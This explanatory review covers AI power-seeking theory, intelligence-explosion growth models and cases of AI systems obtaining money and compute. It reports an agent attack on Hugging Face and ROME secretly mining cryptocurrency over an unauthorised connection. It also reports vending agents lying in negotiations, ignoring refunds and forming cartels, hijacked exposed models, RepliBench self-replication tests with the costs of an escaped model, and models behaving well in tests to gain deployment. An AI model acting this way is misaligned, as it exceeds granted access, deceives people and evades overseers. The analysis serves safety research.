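One view is that any capable agent with a distant goal will want to be well placed to achieve it, but won't necessarily seize resources to do so. A great mathematician would cross the street for 10 million dollars, yet she might not give up years of mathematics to earn it. The president of the United States controls more resources than almost anyone, but the job would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball. Most people would probably accept the money, and many would avoid the presidency.

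Acquiring resources may have a lower opportunity cost for an AI system than for a person. A mathematician has to stop proving theorems while she gets rich, but an AI system could assign some of its copies to earning money while the rest continued with the mathematics. Those copies would still use hardware, so this would be worthwhile only if they earned more than they cost to run. A person can do something similar by investing her savings or hiring a manager, though she would still have to choose the manager and trust him.

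An AI system's weaknesses could make it less inclined to seize resources. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that a system with no body might want people around to trade with. A system built to calculate the digits of π might do better by supporting an economy that makes and improves chips than by seizing the factories. They also describe cases where seizure would be attractive, for instance if the system saw people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material that people also need. They personally estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, but they do not derive this number from a model.

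### Near-absolute power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a result that depends less on how the modeller sets up the world. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that end in final outcomes. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals are generated at random, by a process that favours no outcome in advance, and asks which position it would choose.

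In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries, though some agents will be indifferent because they have no use for the extra ones. If one position lets an agent improve on every lottery in the other, whatever the agent wants, practically every agent with any preferences will choose it and will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it. Money, energy and compute come close to giving this advantage, but Tarsney warns that treating them as useful for every possible goal requires considerable idealisation.

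Real choices usually give an agent some options and take away others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost raises one outcome's probability to 50 per cent and leaves the others at about 17 per cent each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the veto, which removes all risk of it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of that outcome, compared with about 33 per cent under the veto.

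Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by how much power they give could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. In many situations, an observer cannot predict what an agent will do from the fact that power is useful.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing is better for an agent that maximises expected value, because it can always pick the outcome it likes best. Near-absolute power is almost as good. The agent might still not seek it, since the attempt could fail. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 to an agent, failure is worth 0 and its present prospects are worth 0.6. It should try if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If its present prospects are worth 0.95, it needs a chance above 95 per cent.

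Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In a world like today's, with many competing actors, even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power. Seeking power is risky for them and means giving up other things they may want, such as a quiet private life. If future AI systems operate in a similar world, the thesis may be of fairly little use in predicting how they will behave.

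Tarsney's theorems apply equally to people and AI systems, but the two may have different opportunities. A person who tries to rule the world has to rely on supporters who can desert her, and she will die within a few decades. An AI system that had neither limit could have a chance worth taking, even if its attitude to risk were the same as hers. How soon any system could reach that position depends partly on how fast the resources it acquires compound.

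An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, then each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't give way, one can get its preferred outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when an agent that seeks power would also have reason to disempower others.

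### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad separates three claims that supporters of the argument for catastrophic risk often conflate. The first, which he accepts, is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. The third is much stronger, and he thinks the argument needs it. It is that many of these agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

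Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want to be paid, but few commit robbery to get rich and very few try to rule the world. He thinks so few people try to rule the world partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most of them find the idea unappealing.

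The theorems of Turner and colleagues do not establish the strongest of these claims. As they use the term, an agent seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to help people or save the whales. The result about shutdown suggests that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but not that agents would try to disempower humanity in the first place. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to deal with.

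A less formal argument starts from the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. Thorstad replies that this argument works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it outweighs any harm. By contrast, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He also notes that many of the known examples of badly learned goals come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests.

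He expects more capable systems to make fewer mistakes of this sort. To illustrate, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do during a task. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that AI agents will sometimes pursue access that nobody gave them. But nothing the agents did came close to an attempt to disempower humanity, so the attack gives little support to the claim that AI agents would try to do that.

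Thorstad and Tarsney disagree more about how strong the argument for the danger must be than about the mathematics. Thorstad holds that governments' concern about existential risk should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe either, but he says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and the consequences of failure would be severe for it. Calculating that would require a well-founded estimate of the goals that training tends to produce, and none of these models includes one.

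## Growth models of how fast acquired resources compound

People have long reinvested money, land and tools to get more of them. If an AI system could use its gains to buy more or better thinking, and that thinking brought in further gains, its growth might speed up. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this possibility, mostly for AI companies and their investors, who currently decide how to spend the gains.

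### Returns on thinking

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as an open question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which means using thinking to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds that then do more thinking.

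Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that split an atom led to further neutrons. The reaction grows by itself if the average number of these is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the reactor the average was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, and without them the average would have been 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on its delays as well as on how much comes back each time.

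Yudkowsky describes three ways reinvestment by AI systems could turn out. In the "fizzle", ability grows only with the logarithm of the work put into it. With base-10 logarithms, a thousand units of work give an ability of 3, and adding those 3 units to the original thousand raises it to 3.0013. In the "combustion", AI systems join a world economy that has long grown roughly exponentially, and no single system contributes much. In the "explosion", which he defends, one system improves itself very quickly.

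Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion is that people could never reinvest the proceeds of farming, science and computing in their own brains, whereas an AI system could put its gains straight into hardware and better algorithms, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He adds that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans, though he calls his summary of this evidence "incredibly oversimplified". Researchers have measured diminishing returns when they give models more compute, which looks more like the fizzle. But those measurements hold the algorithms fixed, and the case for an explosion assumes that the algorithms improve too.

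### A simple growth equation

Researchers often model self-improvement with differential equations, which Ord calls a logical choice because they are the standard way to model feedback in physics, engineering and economics. A very simple one is

dI/dt = I^k

where I is a system's ability and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. The exponent k, which is not the same as the reactor's multiplication factor, sets how strongly ability affects that rate.

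Suppose ability starts at 1. If k is 0.5, ability at time t is (1 + t/2)², which reaches 4 at time 2. If k is 1, ability grows exponentially and reaches about 7.4 at time 2. If k is 2, ability is 1/(1 − t), which reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and grows without limit as t approaches 1. The table shows how long each doubling takes.

| k | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
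| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

No real system reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues say that frictions usually slow such growth long before that, producing an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI research. A value of k above 1 therefore means growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it. The equation also does not specify whether a unit of time is a month or a century.

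Estimating k requires measuring the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when ability rises by 1 per cent. A more able system does more research, but it has already used up the easier improvements, so the next ones take more work. The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure ability. If researchers used a score equal to the square of I, an exponent of 0.5 would become 0.75. This kind of rescaling never moves k from one side of 1 to the other, so which side k is on matters more than its exact value.

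A single equation also hides the different ways an AI company can reinvest. It can write better software for the chips it already has, which may pay off within months. Designing better chips takes longer. The company can also pay for more chip factories, data centres and power plants, which take years to build and cost far more.

### Better software on the same chips

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the software loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they expand the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. The loop doesn't require new hardware, because a more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more copies of the AI systems.

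Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how one can try to judge the strength of this loop from history. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than research inputs, the returns to research may be strong enough to overcome the fact that improvements get harder to find. Suppose that research inputs tripled while algorithms became nine times as efficient. Once the algorithms themselves multiplied the number of researchers, each round of progress would be bigger than the last. If the same tripling had made algorithms only 1.7 times as efficient, each round would be smaller than the last.

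This inference assumes that a larger workforce of AI copies would be as productive per worker as the smaller human one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If the parameter is 0.5, for instance, a thousand times as much research effort speeds up progress by only about 32 times. In the paper's model, better technology both increases the AI research work done per unit of compute (efficiency) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do (capability). Doubling the level of technology might, for example, double the AI work per chip but cut the human share only from 10 per cent to 7. The model treats the tasks as complements, so additional AI work on the automated tasks helps less and less while people still have to do the rest.

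AI may also be good at improving only some of the software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect this to cause temporary growth spurts. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI speeds up only one, even unlimited progress on that one can at most double overall efficiency.

Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case they describe, ability equals compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality counts only up to the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further adds nothing. The software loop would then stall until someone bought more chips. But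 researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have found other algorithms if it had not.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training trial models, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might have far more ideas than they could test.

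How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and a company multiplies its research labour by 1,000 without adding compute. If the elasticity is 2.58, its research effort rises about 330-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, the effort almost doubles, and if it is 0, the effort doesn't rise at all.

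Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a software-only explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require improvements to become easier to find as algorithms get better. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

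One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the resulting estimate of 2.58 means that companies readily replace one with the other.

The second model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the best models grow, an experiment close to their size needs more compute, so the same chips can run fewer of them. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

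The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This disagrees with the estimate that nine-tenths of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, although the two may define research differently. A wrong ratio could make both estimates wrong, but only if the true ratio changed over time. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because it in effect assumes that the number of experiments never changed.

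### Several loops at once

Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain growth alone may sustain it together. Suppose that improving software by 1 per cent speeds up software research by 0.6 per cent and chip research by 0.5 per cent, and that improving chips by 1 per cent speeds up chip research by 0.6 per cent and software research by 0.5 per cent. Progress in either field alone would slow down, because 0.6 is below 1. But when both improve by 1 per cent, research in each field speeds up by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates.

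Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a general model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

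The six-year figure assumes that software research is already fully automated, so the six years do not start today. The more useful result is that a little automation elsewhere can matter a great deal, because it lets software progress speed up the chip industry and the rest of the economy, whose output then pays for more computing. Fast growth therefore remains possible even if the software loop looks too weak to produce it alone.

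### Chips, factories and power plants

Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold yearly growth in effective compute from three factors, which correspond roughly to the three ways of reinvesting: 3 for algorithms, 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for rising investment. With better algorithms alone, a tenfold increase would take about two years instead of one. With better hardware alone, it would take almost six.

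These factors cover a decade in which companies also hired more researchers and raised more money every year, so they don't measure how strong the loops are. The equation gives growth at a constant rate when k is 1. Finding out whether AI is driving its own progress would require separating its contribution from everything else that grew.

Investment is the hardest factor to sustain. If spending on compute were 1 per cent of world output and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would equal all of today's output in about five years. Investment would therefore have to slow down unless the economy grew extraordinarily fast. Genewein and colleagues think the overall trend might still continue without major obstacles until the end of the decade, given large investments in energy and data centres. Effective compute would then increase about a thousandfold. But they say progress might equally reach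 its natural limits by then.

Data centres also need sites, power connections and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. These figures probably overstate the lost capacity, because a company may build elsewhere when a town refuses. The world's stock of AI chips is still growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to another estimate they cite, though shortages may have slowed this growth.

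*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives an example that can be used to calculate the effect of slower construction. The model has two thresholds: artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence across many kinds of task, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), or much greater ability on the same tasks. In one scenario, software would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, which is about 28 per cent annual growth.

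The result depends on the headroom when the software is first good enough for AGI. Headroom is the available compute divided by the amount AGI needs. With a headroom of 8, compute has to grow another 12.5-fold to support ASI. That takes ln(12.5)/0.25, or 10.1 years, so the hardware is ready before the software. With a headroom of 2, compute has to grow 50-fold.

| Headroom | Delay to AGI | Time from AGI to ASI |
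|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 11.8 years, set by software |
| 2 | None | 15.6 years, set by hardware |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 18.4 years, set by hardware |

Burtsev chose these values for illustration, and his growth rate is far below the recent one. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year, a hundredfold increase would take less than four years, and hardware would not delay ASI in any of the three cases. Physical limits would therefore matter most if construction slowed sharply or if software improved much faster than in this scenario. In either case, even an actor with good algorithms would have to wait for builders and power companies.

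### The price of compute

A shortage could also raise the price of compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that compute will become more expensive as AI gets better, because each chip will earn more. In *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes Patel's example of an AI system as good as a human software engineer that runs on the equivalent of one H100, a common type of AI chip. At current pay for engineers, Patel says, that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times its present price. Less valuable uses, such as generating short videos, would no longer be worth the cost.

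This would change the comparison between the person and the AI system that each received 100 million dollars. The AI system could run 2,000 copies at 50,000 dollars each. If each copy cost 250,000 dollars, it could run only 400, fewer than the 500 employees the person could hire. Most of the gain from copying would go to whoever already owned the chips. Buying compute early would then be more valuable than when prices keep falling.

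Genewein and colleagues expect a fixed AI workload to get cheaper, which could happen even if chip prices rise. Better algorithms could let one chip do several times as much of today's work even as its rent went up. An actor that needed only today's abilities might therefore pay less each year, while one that needed the best models to beat its rivals paid more.

Patel's figure also assumes that engineers' pay stays the same. If companies had enough chips to run millions of AI engineers, these would compete with one another and with people, and the value of an engineer's work would fall. The rent would approach $250,000 only while chips were scarce relative to demand for the work they could do. Patel expects the high prices to be temporary because he thinks robots will eventually make chips for little more than the cost of materials and tools.

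### Whether growth is already self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close the software loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. By this they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, or how much more efficient algorithms become for each 1 per cent increase in research effort;
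- how much a rise in AI ability increases research effort;
- how much more efficient algorithms raise AI ability.

They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The third quantity is then about 6.5, which means that ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points. The second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

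Nobody has measured that effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

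On these figures, the three quantities multiply to about 0.56, so each improvement in algorithms would lead to another about half as large. The loop would roughly double the effect of outside research effort, but it would not keep growing by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker.

The finding that the threshold has not been reached is quite fragile, because other inputs could reverse it. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithms across the whole development process improve tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about twice as high and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But research inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run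 AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the economic loops, which could only make acceleration easier to sustain.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports some evidence that a bottleneck remains. In one experiment, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents handled the engineering well, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results because the experiments were poorly motivated and the findings weren't new. Two papers are a small sample, and a system could speed up research considerably even if it did only the engineering.

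Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the loop is always too weak to amplify itself, yet it brings AGI forward from 24 years away to 21 and ASI from 96 to 74. Crossing the threshold need not cause sudden growth, because each improvement takes time to lead to better research. If every improvement produced 1.5 times as much improvement half a year later, a small lead would take at least about ten months to double, however much hardware its owner had. In Burtsev's basic model, buying more compute speeds up research without changing whether the loop amplifies itself.

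### Who reinvests

Whitfill and Wu model a company that chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a developer that maximises its profit. In both, the AI supplies research labour and people decide what to do with the results. None of the economic models includes an AI system like the one Yudkowsky imagined, which would buy or steal hardware and rewrite its own software.

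Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investors pay for most of their spending because they expect future profits. Investors therefore have to expect an improvement in AI to be profitable before it can lead to more chips. If they lost confidence, the economic loop would weaken even if the technology kept improving.

The gains may also compound more for a whole industry than for any one company. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can amplify one another's progress even when none could sustain it alone, because each learns from the others' papers, tools and former employees. In his model, three such laboratories that share openly get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three that share little. Laboratories that share little also grow further apart in ability, so secrecy can slow the group while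 increasing the leader's advantage.

An AI system that wanted to compound its own resources would need to keep what it earned. Suppose its work brings in 40 per cent a year on 100 million dollars of hardware. If its owner reinvests all the income, the owner's holdings reach about 2.9 billion dollars after ten years. If the system instead starts with the same 100 million and is somehow allowed to keep a tenth of the income, its holdings grow by 4 per cent a year and reach only about 148 million. To match the owner's growth, the system would have to control all of the income or influence the people who decide how to spend it.

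## How AI systems have obtained money and compute so far

Nearly all the compute that AI systems use today comes from companies that chose to provide it. AI agents have also earned money, mostly in simulations, and a few have taken hardware or access that nobody gave them.

### What each resource would provide

In 2021, Carlsmith listed resources that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, might use to gain power. He describes the list as speculative and wrote it partly to show that a system can seek power without getting it.

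| Resource | What it would add | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More copies, higher speed and the means to train new AI systems | Demand from other users, and chip factories that cost billions of dollars |
| Money | A way to buy hardware, services and influence | The system's starting position, its abilities and its competitors |
| Automated infrastructure | Control of factories, laboratories, vehicles or power grids without workers | How much of the world's infrastructure runs without people |
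| Human labour | Work that the system can't do itself | The need to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people |

A system could exchange some of these resources for others, for instance by renting chips with money it had earned. The other party to each exchange might ask questions, so Carlsmith lists secrecy as a separate factor. He also notes that research and manufacturing can require facilities that are hard to hide. A system could need even more compute to improve itself through training than its developers used to create it.

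An agent's success also depends on the defences of its time, which other AI systems might help to run. Even an agent that hacked better than any human expert might fail against them.

### Compute that people provide

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a single hacking test, including those that went on to attack Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. The companies provided the hardware these agents started with, so the agents didn't have to earn or steal it.

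*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team using Alibaba Cloud's servers, describes how developers distribute compute during training. The team built ROME, an open-source model that writes software and does other tasks on a computer. They trained it on over a million recorded attempts at tasks and had it practise in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to contain an agent's actions. The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

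Practice takes up about 70 per cent of the time in this kind of training, according to earlier estimates. ROME's developers therefore wrote software that moves chips between practice and updating the model's weights. The software first assigns every chip to practice, then moves some to the update once enough attempts have finished, and returns them afterward. The compute available to ROME for practice rose and fell throughout training as a result, without any action by the model.

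AI systems have obtained far more through compute that people provide than in any other way, but this is little evidence of the systems' motives. Carlsmith argues that a system with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to behave well in tests, because developers deploy systems that seem useful and safe, and deployment would give it more influence. An observer who saw only the good behaviour couldn't tell such a system from one that was simply helpful. Carlsmith also expects companies and governments to keep deploying useful systems that they have doubts about, because holding back would put them behind their rivals.

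This channel also gives the systems little independence. The operator chooses the work, and can usually end a run at any time.

### Money that agents earn

The best-known test of whether AI agents can make money is Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. A model receives 500 dollars and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and answers customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that some suppliers are adversarial and some deliveries arrive late or never. The score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs.

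Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average balance of 11,182 dollars, about 22 times its starting capital. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about 63,000 dollars, though this figure does not come from people taking the same test. Claude Opus 5 reached about 18 per cent of that estimate. One run uses between 60 million and 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

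The 22-fold gain can't be treated as a growth rate, because a vending machine business can sell only so much before it runs out of customers. An owner with a thousand times the capital couldn't expect a thousand times the profit. The test also scores only the bank balance, so it can't show whether an agent would spend its profit on more hardware for itself.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several models run rival businesses and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a round that July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200.

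TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in these contests Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens and had no clear penalty. It once recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. The agents could report problems to the simulated management, but every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

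Andon Labs had told each model to make more money than the others, so the models didn't come up with the goal of profit themselves. We can learn more about the models from the methods they chose. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. As the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, the model sought control over another business because that would help it achieve the goal it had been given.

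Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports finding no deception or power-seeking by Claude Opus 4.8, although the model still joined some price cartels. Claude Opus 4.8 also performed worse, which might suggest that misconduct is profitable, but GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six Arena runs, against $8.54 for Claude Opus 5, and still finished ahead. These comparisons don't settle how much the misconduct was worth, because the models differ in too many other ways.

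A simulation is also weak evidence of what a model would do in a real shop, because no real customer went without a refund and the model may have suspected this. Andon Labs and Anthropic tested an agent in a real shop in an experiment called Project Vend. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the agent could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but the shop was unprofitable at first because the agent's mistakes added up and customers exploited its discounts. Results improved in a second phase, but the companies had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles all at once, so nobody can tell which of these changes helped.

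### Compute that agents take

The clearest case of an agent diverting hardware without being told to occurred during ROME's training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was trying to reach parts of the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital coins.

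The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The engineers compared the times of the alerts with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with periods when ROME was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency.

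The agent had not been instructed to take either action, and its tasks required neither. *Let It Flow* calls them "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools through reinforcement learning. The team responded by building practice tasks with hidden security traps and producing examples of safe behaviour for the model to learn from.

The incident looks like the resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but the coins would have helped ROME only if it could have spent them later. The team doesn't report that ROME spent any or tried to save them for another run. The team's account of the incident gives no figure for the chips diverted or the coins mined and doesn't quote the model's reasoning.

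ROME may have reproduced a sequence of commands from its training data, which included code from public repositories and commands from developers' forums, with no further aim. A malicious file among its working materials might also have prompted the mining. The match between the alerts and the logs is good evidence that the agent carried out the mining, but much weaker evidence that it wanted the proceeds.

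The security company Symantec uncovered a case in the summer of 2026 in which the aim clearly came from people. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes an attack tool that looks for AI models whose owners have left them open to anyone on the internet. The tool has no model of its own, so it sends instructions to a stranger's model, which plans and directs the attack while the owner pays for the computing.

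Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it their entire set of instructions for an AI model. The model was to find new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. A day later, the decoy received a second request, which contained a hidden program for installing mining software. The decoy did not carry out either request.

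The operators wanted free computing power, anonymity and a way around the bans that AI companies impose on abusers. None of this required the model to have any interest in resources. The decoy does not show how much the operators stole elsewhere or how often real models obeyed. While Symantec monitored the decoy, it received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for models and configuration files or attempts to use stolen access keys, which suggests that many other people are looking for compute to steal.

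Carlsmith's earlier example of an easily corrected problem was a laboratory noticing its AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet. The ROME case was slightly harder because the team noticed the traffic before it knew that its own model was responsible. People can mistake an agent that takes its operator's hardware for an ordinary intruder, or think a model has gone rogue when an intruder is directing it.

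### Copying without an owner

An AI system could escape its dependence on an operator by copying itself to hardware it had bought or stolen. AISI built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, to measure whether models could do this. RepliBench divides the process into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's own weights out of the developer's systems, setting up that copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time.

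The five leading models in the first study posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly. In the institute's later figures, the success rate on replication sub-tasks rises from under 5 per cent for older models to over 60 per cent for newer ones. The institute cautions that models that succeed in simplified tests may not succeed under real conditions.

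A model can also do well on each stage and still be unlikely to complete all four. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each stage, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. A population of copies would keep up its numbers only if each copy left, on average, one working successor before somebody shut it down. At 13 per cent, that would take about eight attempts per copy, and each attempt is another chance for someone to notice. Small improvements could matter a great deal near the threshold, as in Yudkowsky's reactor. If the chance at each stage rose to 85 per cent, about two attempts would be enough.

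An escaped system would also need to pay for its hardware or keep stealing it. By Dwarkesh Patel's figures, an H100 chip now rents for about 17,000 dollars a year. If a leading model has 10 trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, its file takes up 5 terabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need nine servers to hold the file and leave some memory for computation. Renting the 72 chips would cost about 1.2 million dollars a year.

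If Claude Opus 5's average balance in Vending-Bench 2 were real money, it would pay the system's rent for a little over three days. Paying a full year's rent would take the profits of about 115 such businesses. If each business used 100 million tokens a year, running them all would take about 365 tokens a second, so finding enough customers would probably be harder than finding the computing power to serve them.

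A small model with 30 billion weights would be cheaper to run because it would fit on a single chip. Renting that chip would still cost more than Claude Opus 5 earned in the simulated year, and a model that size would probably earn less. These figures depend on a simulated business, an assumed model size and a rent that may rise. They suggest that an escaped system could not support itself by running one vending machine, but they are weak evidence of what it could earn through fraud or by selling software. A system on stolen hardware would pay no rent, and how long it kept running would depend mainly on how long it avoided detection.

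Some forecasters expected this kind of replication to have begun by now. In a variant of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about rapid AI progress, self-replicating AI systems spread without human oversight from mid-2026 and cause crises that push governments to cooperate. By October 2026, no comparable case had become public.

### Why acquisition hasn't lasted

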